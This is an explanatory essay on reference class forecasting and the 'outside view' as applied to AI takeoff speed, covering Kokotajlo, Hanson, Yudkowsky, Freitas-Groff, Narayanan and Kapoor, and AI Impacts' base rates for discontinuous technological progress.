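# Reference classes and the outside view in forecasting AI takeoff

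## What the inside and outside views are, and the proposal to drop the terms

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effect on the world speeds up sharply. Its speed matters because a slow takeoff would give governments, companies and researchers time to find and fix problems in one generation of systems before the next arrives. In a fast takeoff, they would have to rely on the safeguards they had when it began. A fast takeoff would also make it easier for whoever leads at the start to end up far ahead of everyone else.

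No AI takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters have no record of how long one takes. Some look at the wider history of technology and economic growth and ask how often similar changes came in a sudden jump. Others distrust such comparisons and reason from what they know about AI itself. Both groups use terms from the psychology of planning, calling the first approach the "outside view" and the second the "inside view".

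A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. *Reference class forecasting* means estimating a probability from that frequency. The standard example, also used in the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, is a team designing an academic curriculum. Suppose 40 teams have done this before and 10 finished within two years. The base rate is 10/40, so a forecaster taking the outside view gives the new team a 25% chance of finishing within two years. A forecaster taking the inside view studies the new curriculum and the people designing it, and estimates how long each stage should take them.

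Forecasts of AI takeoff often concern a *discontinuity*, a jump in some metric well above its past trend. Forecasters measure the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a speed record had been rising by 5 km/h a year and a new machine raised it by 50 km/h all at once, the jump would equal ten years of progress.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo defined the outside view in a 1993 paper. In their definition, it "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand", does not try to foresee how the project will unfold, and "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases" that resemble the present one in relevant respects. The definition does not specify which respects are relevant, so someone has to decide.

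### The evidence from planning and from tournaments

Much of the outside view's reputation rests on studies of people planning ordinary tasks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) recounts two of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, though he goes on to attack how others use them. In one, experimenters asked one group to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the experimenters asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

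These results are often cited together, but they support somewhat different lessons. The shoppers who planned in detail missed by more than four days and the others by one, so detailed planning made the forecast worse. But nothing in Yudkowsky's account suggests that either group thought about earlier Christmases, so the experiment is weak evidence for using base rates. The essay study is better evidence, because the students could have forecast accurately from memory and did not. They had also written many essays under much the same conditions. Yudkowsky later used this similarity between past cases and the new one as his test for telling a true reference class from a mere *analogy*, a comparison with few past cases or with loosely similar ones.

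Philip Tetlock, also a psychologist, ran forecasting tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on questions about politics and economics, and he studied how the most accurate of them, the "superforecasters", made their forecasts. His best-known advice is to start from the outside view and then adjust. In the fuller procedure, forecasters break a question into parts that they can estimate more rigorously, look for a base rate for each part, and adjust it cautiously for the particulars. They then seek out other people's perspectives, repeat the process until more effort is no longer worthwhile, and combine the results. The tournaments add some reason to think that base rates help with questions much messier than when someone will finish their homework. Forecasters still need the inside view, both to break the question into parts and to correct the base rates.

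Anyone who follows this advice runs into what philosophers of probability call the *reference class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Suppose a student wants to know how likely she is to hand in her next essay late. She was late with 5 of her last 20 essays, or 25%. Four of those 20 were joint essays, like the new one, and she was late with three of them, or 75%. Across her department, students hand in 10% of their essays late. All three figures are correct, and the new essay belongs to all three classes. The joint essays resemble it most closely, but there are only four of them. Probability theory does not determine which figure she should use. She can keep a record for another two years and see which class predicts best, but people forecasting the first AI takeoff have no earlier takeoffs on which to test their classes.

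### Kokotajlo's two lists

By 2021 "outside view" had become a term of praise among people who forecast AI, many of whom write on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. On June 17 of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* that they stop using the term. In LessWrong's jargon, to "taboo" a word is to stop using it and say what you mean in other words. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had himself reviewed the research behind Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* and urged people to take the outside view far more often than comes naturally.

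Kokotajlo opens with a remark he had heard, that any attempt to understand takeoff must use outside-view considerations because nobody has ever seen one. He calls this "exactly backwards", because long experience of past takeoffs is what would make the outside view work. One commenter defended the remark, arguing that a forecaster without past cases lacks a good model even more than a good reference class. Kokotajlo replied that models often work in wholly new situations. The engineers who first landed people on the Moon had no earlier crewed landings to consult, so they worked from an understanding of the mechanics.

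At the core of the post, he lists what people, himself included, were doing when they said they were taking the outside view, and makes a second list for the inside view. He compiled both lists from what he calls a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people.

| What people do | What they call it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Outside view | Counting how often similar events happened in similar situations |
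| Trend extrapolation (extending a measured curve into the future) | Outside view | Dating the arrival of human-level AI from the curve of gross world product |
| "Foxy aggregation" | Outside view | Averaging several methods, with weights that come from intuition |
| Bias correction | Outside view | Lengthening a forecast because one's circle attracts people who expect AI soon |
| Deference to the many | Outside view | Adopting the result of an expert survey, or the market's opinion |
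| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Outside view | Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction |
| Priors | Outside view | Calling an event improbable from the start, sometimes on a hunch |
| "Gears-level" model | Inside view | Arguing from the structure of language data to the computing power that human-level AI needs |
| Any model at all | Inside view | Treating AI progress as a function of computing power and time |
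| Deference to the few | Inside view | Adopting the opinion of the people one trusts most |
| Detailed imagining | Inside view | Picturing vastly larger versions of today's systems and judging what they could do |
| Trend extrapolation with a reason for choosing the trend | Inside view | Extending the curve of computing power because it drives AI progress |
| Subject-matter expertise | Inside view | Forecasting from experience in computational neuroscience |
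| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Both | Estimating when AI will arrive from the computing power that training it may take |

Cotra's model is on both lists because the label depends on what one compares it with. It looks like an inside view next to a bare extrapolation of economic output, since she models what drives AI progress, but like an outside view next to simply deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Trend extrapolation and deference are also on both lists, in slightly different versions.

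A defender of the terms could answer that the line between them was never sharp. The economist Robin Hanson, who forecasts AI's effects from the history of economic growth, said so in 2010 in his reply to Yudkowsky. He described a continuum in which outside views use abstractions close to the surface of things, whose value is widely known, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. That would explain how Cotra's model can be classed as either, but it doesn't help a listener who hears only the label. Kokotajlo grants that the items on each list may share some pattern, but he thinks he could regroup all the items by several other distinctions that are at least as principled.

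### His three complaints

Kokotajlo's simplest complaint is that when someone says an event seems unlikely "on the outside view", he cannot tell how they reached that judgment until he asks. Sometimes the speaker is relying on a dataset, as with the four reference classes that the researcher Tom Davidson assembled for the arrival of transformative AI, and sometimes they just find the idea weird.

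Kokotajlo also objects to a recipe that he thinks many people have taken from the forecasting literature, and that he had followed himself. They apply some outside-view methods, add some inside-view methods only if they feel expert in the subject, and take a weighted sum, choosing the weights by intuition. Kokotajlo denies that this is Tetlock's advice or the lesson of the tournaments. A commenter on LessWrong found the denial puzzling, since "start with the outside view, then adjust" sounds much the same. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not only experts, and has a good deal of evidence that experts do badly when they rely on the inside view. He added that the longer procedure, in which forecasters split up a question, adjust each base rate and then start afresh from another perspective, differs from forming two opinions and averaging them. The point about experts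 is stronger, because Tetlock's procedure also ends by combining several estimates, which requires judgment too.

Kokotajlo's last complaint, and the one that matters most for arguments about takeoff, is that people extend the good reputation of reference class forecasting to other methods. His main example is bias correction. A forecaster notices that people around her are inclined to expect AI soon, so she moves her own estimate later "in accordance with the outside view". She has used intuition to decide how far to move it, and she has not asked whether other biases push the opposite way. In the essay study, the students' record determined the size of the correction. They planned to finish 10 days before the deadline but had usually finished one day before, so the correction was nine days. Without a record, the forecaster is guessing. Kokotajlo does not call the guess illegitimate, but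 he says the experiments do not support it.

He reckons that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. This is an impression rather than a count, and other people in the same circles reported a different impression.

He wants to keep all the methods. "I love reference classes!" he writes, and he says that every tool on both lists has its proper use, even the anti-weirdness heuristic. He considered asking people to return to the original meaning but decided to offer a list of more precise terms instead. Many are the names in the table: reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, bias correction and deference. He adds "analogy" for comparisons that fall short of a reference class, "independent impression" for what one would believe if one deferred to nobody, and "wild guess" for a number that might have been different if one had made it up yesterday. Someone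 who uses the term "priors" should also say whether the prior comes from a reference class, a model or intuition.

### The replies

Yudkowsky shares Kokotajlo's dislike of loose outside views, but he doubted that dropping the term would help. He predicted that people would keep doing the same thing and call it "reference class forecasting", because they like being able to pick a class that gives the answer they want and then claim the authority of Tetlock's superforecasters for it. Kokotajlo agreed that much of what goes by that name is analogy, and often poor analogy. He still preferred the longer term because, unlike "outside view", it prompts listeners to ask which reference class the speaker means and why it is the best one.

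The fullest defence of the old terms came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. He is very probably the researcher Ben Garfinkel, because he mentions his own recent post on democracy, and Garfinkel had published *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) that February. In his experience opacity was rarely a problem, because people who extrapolate a trend name the trend and people who defer to experts name the experts. He would change only the article, from "the outside view", which suggests that there is a single relevant one (a fault he admitted in his own post), to "an outside view", which leaves room for others. He also thought that most of the items on Kokotajlo's first list share a method, which is to reason from statistics or reference classes without a causal model of the thing in question. The anti-weirdness heuristic fits too, because someone who dismisses a flyer about a secret cancer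 cure is relying on the class of weird claims that turn up on flyers, nearly all of which are false.

Garfinkel worried more that intellectuals use such methods too little, partly because causal arguments are more satisfying and display more knowledge. In an example from AI forecasting, he recalled often hearing, some years earlier, that AI had reached roughly the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain. Human-level intelligence should therefore arrive with human-level computing power, the argument went, perhaps quite soon. But clever people had been comparing AI to insects for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 1998, thought AI had reached insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought it had only just done so when he wrote his book *Mind Children*. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, spent part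 of the 1990s on a research programme intended to progress from insect to human intelligence. Garfinkel thought that this record should have made people slower to shorten their forecasts. AI's rapid progress since then has made short forecasts look better, but it does little to support the insect argument, which others had made decades too early.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but replied that it did not address what he was arguing. He said he would have written a very different post if he had meant that people overrate the first list and underrate the second. The studies show that people sometimes neglect reference classes in the strict sense, and he asked what evidence there was that they neglect everything else on the list. Garfinkel thought Tetlock's results had some relevance to most of the list, but less for questions further from those in the tournaments. Garfinkel conceded that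 anyone examining a particular forecast in depth should use more specific terms. They still disagreed largely about how people talk, and each had only his own conversations as evidence.

LessWrong users discussed *Taboo "Outside View"* again when they reviewed the best writing of 2021. Alex Altair, whose review won a prize according to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, thought a permanent ban much too strong. He argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", and those concepts survive. Tabooing a word, he said, was meant to help people recall why they formed the concept, not to abolish it. He preferred that speakers consider a more specific term and listeners ask for one. He added that invoking the taboo in conversation had usually not helped. Another reviewer, writing under the LessWrong version of the post, reported that someone had cited it in person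 and the discussion had improved immediately. Kokotajlo called the milder version "very sensible" but stood by his own, and suggested a poll to find out whether people had applied the taboo too zealously. Writers on the site were still linking to the post in June 2026.

Another reviewer kept using both labels because they distinguish two kinds of argument. In the reviewer's account, methods on the outside list use patterns as evidence, while those on the inside list involve reasoning about mechanisms and causes. Knowing which kind of argument is being made helps in judging what could count against it. This is close to Garfinkel's definition, and Kahneman and his co-authors make much the same distinction in their book *Noise*, where they sometimes write of "statistical" and "causal" thinking. The reviewer attached no prestige to either side and did not assume that an argument has science behind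 it just because it relies on patterns. Hanson's forecast treats the coming of AI as the next step in a series that includes farming and industry. The reviewer had liked Kokotajlo's post for confirming a suspicion that calling this "the outside view" made the reasoning sound stronger than it was.

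## Which past events AI should be compared with

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, derived his series of growth eras by fitting curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years, adapted from the economic historian Brad De Long. He looked for long periods with a roughly constant doubling time, which he calls *growth modes*. In one fit, output doubled about every 230,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 860 years once farming dominated, and every 15 years under modern industry. Before humans he places a mode in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

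### Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode

In 2008 Hanson used this history to forecast the growth mode that would follow industry. He presented the forecast as an outside view in a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, where "singularity" means a switch from one growth mode to a faster one. In an IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that the most likely cause of the next switch was machines as intelligent as people, because they would relieve a shortage of human time and attention that holds back the whole economy. In both pieces he forecast that the economy would take a week to a month to double in the next mode.

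The forecast assumes that the next switch will speed up growth by about as much as the earlier ones did. The doubling time fell from 230,000 years to 860 in the switch from hunting to farming, a factor of about 267, and from 860 years to 15 in the switch from farming to industry, a factor of about 57. Dividing the present 15 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of about 20 to 96 days, which is longer than Hanson's figure.

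He does not explain the difference in the 2008 article, but the earlier paper, which contains two models, offers a likely explanation. The first model adds up the output of each mode. The second, which Hanson prefers, combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). A large *a* makes the switch between them sudden, and an *a* close to zero makes it gradual. The best-fitting *a* is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, so in this model the industrial transition is still going on. Industry by itself doubles every 6.3 years in the model, and the world economy takes 15 only because the older mode is still slowing it down.

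Applied to a doubling time of 6.3 years, the speed-ups in this model give a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The rounder speed-ups in the 2008 article, 60 to 250 times, give nine days to a little over five weeks. That is close to Hanson's forecast of "a week to a month", though he does not say he calculated it this way. If he did, his forecast starts from a growth rate he inferred from a curve, about 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

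The two models fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but they give very different forecasts. The first model needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to fit the slow start of industry. If that counts as a separate mode, there are two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times, and the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson had forecast "between one month and four years" in a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Four years is more than 100 times the roughly two weeks his preferred model gives.

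Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The first then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the one he prefers predicted only 22-fold. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so this tests forecasting only within a growth mode. A harder test is to imagine someone using his method in 1700, when the only economic transition on record was the switch from hunting to farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 860 years by 267, the speedup from that switch, gives a next doubling time of about three years. The economy reached about 15, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of almost five. It would still have been far better than expecting output to keep doubling every 860 years, although the forecaster would have had to guess whether and when the change would come.

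Hanson also thought that early adopters had gained a smaller advantage at each successive transition, partly because people had become better at sharing information. He therefore expected "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world", while Yudkowsky expected roughly that.

### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compared Hanson's series with two other reference classes. A LessWrong user called taw had put the singularity, meaning an AI that rapidly improves itself, in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". According to taw, such beliefs had come true 0% of the time, so people should dismiss this one too. Yudkowsky's own class was changes in the kind of process that designs things. Its two members are the origin of life, which started evolution, and the arrival of human designers, who work differently from evolution.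 He concluded from them that people who expect things to continue much as before end up looking far too cautious.

| Proposed by | Past cases | Forecast for AI | What people could say if it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Animal brains, hunting, farming, industry | The whole economy starts doubling in weeks | AI was like the invention of agriculture |
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much happens | AI was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel |
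| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, human design | A break far larger than past trends suggest | AI was like the origin of life |

Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange *reference class tennis*. His main complaint, shown in the last column, is that whatever happens, someone will be able to point to a class that it fits, but nobody can tell beforehand which class that will be.

Hanson and taw also count different things. Hanson counts transitions that took place. His class contains no failures, so he can use it to estimate how large another transition would be, but not how likely one is. taw counts beliefs, and none of the beliefs in his class, as he defines it, came true. Other LessWrong users objected that the Industrial Revolution had brought a new world, and one of them got the opposite answer by redefining the class as enormous changes in society.

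In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over which past events to compare AI with, in blog posts they later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. Hanson thought nobody had come closer to doing what people feared an AI would do, which was to improve itself in private until it could overtake everyone else. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Engelbart differed from the two cases in which a takeover of the world had succeeded, and added that he did not mean farming or industry. He had earlier rejected Hanson's list of transitions because farming "sets too low a standard". By then they were arguing about how big a change AI would be, which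 the past cases were supposed to help them estimate.

### Yudkowsky's test for an analogy

Yudkowsky allows some reference classes. His test, stated most plainly in his 2021 reply to Kokotajlo, is whether the new case differs more from the past cases than they differ from each other. If it does, the argument is an analogy, and the good results of reference class forecasting do not carry over to it.

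A student's record on past essays is a good guide to when the next one will be finished. In Yudkowsky's made-up example, a student planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early, and Yudkowsky would bet on one day early. The same person is doing the same sort of work for the same sort of deadline, and Yudkowsky has well over a hundred other cases showing that students behave this way. A doctoral thesis would differ from the three assignments much more than they differ from one another, so the record would be a poor guide to when the student would finish it.

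Yudkowsky thought Hanson's argument interesting but did not accept it, because "the distances of difference are too large". The test is harder to apply here than he suggests, because Hanson's past cases also differ greatly from each other. They run from the evolution of brains to the spread of hunters, then to farming and industry, and even the quantity that doubles changes along the way. AI may differ from industry no more than farming differs from the evolution of brains, in which case it belongs in the series. But a class loose enough to include all of these, with only three or four members, is weak evidence. A forecaster could keep only farming and industry, which have more in common. People went on doing most of the thinking in both, so an AI that replaced them would not fit this narrower class. One of the first comments on *Outside View of Singularity* made a similar point, that farming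 put nobody out of work and industry left displaced workers other jobs to go to, but AI might not leave them any.

Yudkowsky's own class is no better, because it has only two members and they have little in common. He accepts this, writing that the dawn of self-improving AI is neither the dawn of life nor the dawn of human intelligence, and that he would rather reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions. A LessWrong user later complained that this was another way of winning at reference class tennis, because it puts AI in a class of things that people should discuss without looking at the record. Yudkowsky answered that by the same logic bald is a hair colour. He has a point, but someone who declines to use a class still has to show that their causal reasoning is reliable, and such reasoning has no track record on AI takeoff either.

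### How Hanson and others answered

Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had been unfair to him. He said he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had done much more than project a growth rate from three earlier jumps. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, so he cared about how well grounded each side's abstractions were. He wanted to compare the track record of concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" with that of his own. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the argument, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post.

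The post supports Yudkowsky on this, because Hanson warns readers to "expect to hear excuses" from anyone who thinks the next transition will be an exception. But Hanson's work as a whole supports his own side. In IEEE Spectrum he gives economic reasons for expecting faster growth, including that manufacturers could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate human ones. That argument does not depend on the growth modes.

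In another answer, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that "the same bag" differs from "a similar bag" in more than degree. Even someone predicting this year's Christmas shopping has to decide whether to count the last ten years, every year since becoming an adult, or a whole lifetime. That is true, but the choice hardly matters there, because all three records are likely to give dates within a few days of each other. It matters much more for AI, because Hanson's class implies an economy that doubles every few weeks and taw's implies no change at all.

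Defenders of reference classes can also point to Tetlock's tournaments, where the best forecasters did well even though they had to choose among many possible classes. Yudkowsky thinks they succeeded by doing things like extending a 20-year trend by five years, while allowing for the chance that it would break. He denies that they picked five historical events with the same outcome and predicted the same for a sixth. The forecasters also found out fairly soon whether they had been right, so they could learn which kinds of classes to trust.

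### Using many classes at once

Forecasters can deal with rival reference classes by using all of them and seeing how much the answers differ. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He estimated how likely AI more capable than humans is to cause human extinction and what share of humanity's resources it might come to control, but not how soon it would arrive. For each class, his estimate of the extinction risk over the first fifty years is an average weighted by his own judgment.

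| Reference class | What he counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions, of which there are none | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other supposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.005% |

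The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Choices within a class can matter nearly as much. About 67% of the genera of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, the highest extinction rate he uses. If the class is all great apes, only one of the four genera has caused such extinctions, so he divides by four and gets 17%. If it is all primates, he divides by 72 and gets 0.9%. All three figures use the same fossil record and differ only in which animals count as relevantly like an advanced AI.

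No past invention in this class has caused an extinction. Freitas-Groff estimates the probability with a standard formula that starts with an even chance and lowers it with each harmless case, whereas taw concluded that an outcome that had never occurred had zero probability. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the formula gives 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is about 6% for seven inventions and about 0.6% for eighty. Freitas-Groff's own estimates run from 0.6% to 6.3%, so the result depends heavily on how many past inventions one considers threatening, as well as on the starting assumption.

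Combining the classes in different ways, he gets probabilities of human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of present human resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%. He calls these starting points and encourages people to adjust them.

He finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that laying them out shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his own results, people who think of AI as a new intelligent species have the most reason to worry. Listing the classes helps two people find the source of their disagreement, but it doesn't bring them much closer to agreement, because he gave the species class the most weight based on his own judgment, and someone who thinks AI is more like a consumer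 product will weight the classes differently.

### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grouped AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They objected to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", but thought its effects could still be large. Electricity's effects were far-reaching but took decades, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around it.

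They expect the slow part of that history to repeat. In slides on the argument, Narayanan distinguishes inventing new AI methods from turning them into products and from people adopting those products. After interviewing him, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly summarized the idea that adoption sets the pace of change and has to wait for infrastructure and for people to adapt. AI could therefore improve very quickly in the laboratory while the economy changes at an ordinary pace. So the history of electricity is mainly relevant to how fast AI changes the economy, rather than how fast its abilities grow.

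People were still arguing about the comparison in 2026. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. He sees no reason why it shouldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and train AI on the recordings. If he is right, electricity is a poor guide to the future of work, because it never took over the jobs it created. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had a similar worry about comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, which was that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but it is unclear where they would move if AI replaced mental work too.

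Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, took the other side in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he gave to historians that November. He said people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". He and theahura could both be right, because Vinsel is describing how people use current systems and theahura is predicting what later ones will be able to do.

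In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example if AI begins to improve itself. He also said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. A forecaster can therefore use the comparison with electricity to estimate how quickly businesses will adopt AI if progress stays continuous, but not as evidence that progress will stay continuous.

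## How the choice of metric changes the base rate

To find out how often progress jumps, researchers need a record of that progress and a rule for what counts as a jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, sets out such a rule and applies it to trends ranging from the height of pyramids to the strength of chess programs. Its main authors are Kokotajlo, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and Asya Bergal.

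### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then looked for metrics with a historical record. One technology can have many metrics. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of cotton. A new gin might change how much cotton a worker gins per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries. The researchers chose metrics partly by how likely a jump seemed and partly by what data they could find.

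They then decided what shape the earlier trend had, usually a straight line or an exponential, and worked out its average progress per year. The size of a jump in years is:

(new value − previous value) / past progress per year − years since the previous value

In their example, a metric stands at 600 units after rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 95-year discontinuity. By this measure, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once shows no discontinuity.

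For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units, which can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a metric goes from 100 to 200 in ten years and to 400 in another ten, then reaches 1,600 five years later. A linear trend through the first 20 years rises by 15 a year, so the last step is 80 years of progress in five, a jump of 75 years. An exponential trend doubles every ten years, so the same step is two doublings, or 20 years of progress in five, a jump of 15 years.

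AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 100 years "large". A researcher also judged, without a formula, whether each jump clearly departed from a well-formed trend, and if so called it "robust". The trend has to be well-formed because a new point far from the line is not very surprising when the earlier points are few or scattered.

### Several base rates from the same data

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had a large robust one. All the large robust discontinuities came from just ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons.

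The 32% is the share of trends that had such a jump at some point in the period studied, which was a few decades for some trends and thousands of years for others. The same data give other base rates:

| What one counts | How much of it involved large robust discontinuities |
|---|---|
| Trends | 32% had at least one |
| Years | About 0.001 jumps per trend per year |
| New data points | 1.4% |
| Total progress | 14% |

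At a rate of 0.001 a year, the chance of a jump in the next ten years is about 1%. But the 14% figure is more useful for estimating whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump, because it measures the share of the trends' progress that came in jumps.

Even the yearly rate depends on how one averages. Suppose one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had none in 9,900 years. Averaging their two rates gives 0.5% a year, but pooling their years gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. The figure of 0.001, or 0.1% a year, is an average of the trends' separate rates. Pooling all the years gives a lower rate of about 0.02%, mostly because a few trends include thousands of years with poor data.

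AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so none of these figures estimates the rate for technology in general. It asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for them, and searched online for graphs with abrupt changes. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest 15 of those along with 25 smooth ones. The researchers would find jumps in 37.5% of their sample, although the true rate is 2%. AI Impacts therefore says that its 32% could at best inform an upper bound. Even that bound is rough, because the researchers studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

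### Sempere's count

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get around the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

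Sempere then assumed that a third of the 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, which gives four out of 50, or 8%. He thought that standard was too strict because it excludes jumps that probably happened but have poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press reached Europe.

Sempere's yearly rate depends heavily on when he starts counting. The average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.001 jumps a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. When he left out printing and started in 1750, or later for technologies that began later, the average fell to 88 years, or about 0.01 jumps a year. Both averages include only technologies that did jump. He multiplied the faster rate by a rounded 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, which gives 0.1% a year for a technology we know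 nothing else about.

For AI, he raised the 10% to about 30%. He also raised the yearly chance, if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, from 1% to perhaps 2%. One reason was that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. He said he was not making the adjustment "in a principled way" but drawing on his experience as a forecaster. So even if a rate for all technologies applies to AI, about two thirds of the 30% comes from his judgment about AI.

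A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the two counts covered different stages of the same search. Sempere had judged how many technologies in general looked promising, while AI Impacts had measured how many promising candidates held up. Eight technologies were in both counts. Sempere had listed seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven. That is 43%, somewhat more than the third he had assumed, and would raise his figure from four out of 50 to about five.

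But the researcher also thought the true rate for a single technology might be much lower. Sempere's entries range from broad fields, such as robotics, to narrow technologies, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to have had a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI may be best thought of as a broad field too, but then many of its jumps would not matter for safety. For example, a jump in diagnosing cancer seemed much less worrying to the researcher than a jump in predicting geopolitics.

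Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps were equally common in both (24%), while medium jumps were more common in the broad categories (29% versus 10%). This is some evidence against the researcher's explanation, but with only 12 big jumps in all, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

### How the metric and the curve decide the verdict

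Two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a jump. AI Impacts' own cases include several in which another metric or another curve changes the result:

| Case | How one measures it | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First nuclear weapons | Cost-effectiveness | No clear jump |
| Eiffel Tower | Tallest structure ever built | About 10,000 years |
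| Eiffel Tower | Tallest freestanding structure then standing | 54 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship | Size, on an exponential curve | About 400 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship | Size, on a hyperbolic curve | 11 or 13 years |

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They were also very expensive, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost is weak. Energy per weight is the better metric for judging whether a single aircraft can destroy a city, while cost is better for judging how many cities a country can afford to destroy.

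The number of jumps in ship size depends on the growth curve one expects. If one expects linear or exponential growth, the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years in tonnage, a measure of capacity, and six in displacement, or weight, between 1637 and 1876. All of these jumps disappear on a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. But the hyperbolic curve for ships reaches infinity in the late 1860s, so a shipbuilder who trusted it shortly before then would have expected ships of unlimited size within a few years. Hanson's two models of growth modes likewise gave very different forecasts, though they fitted the past about equally well.

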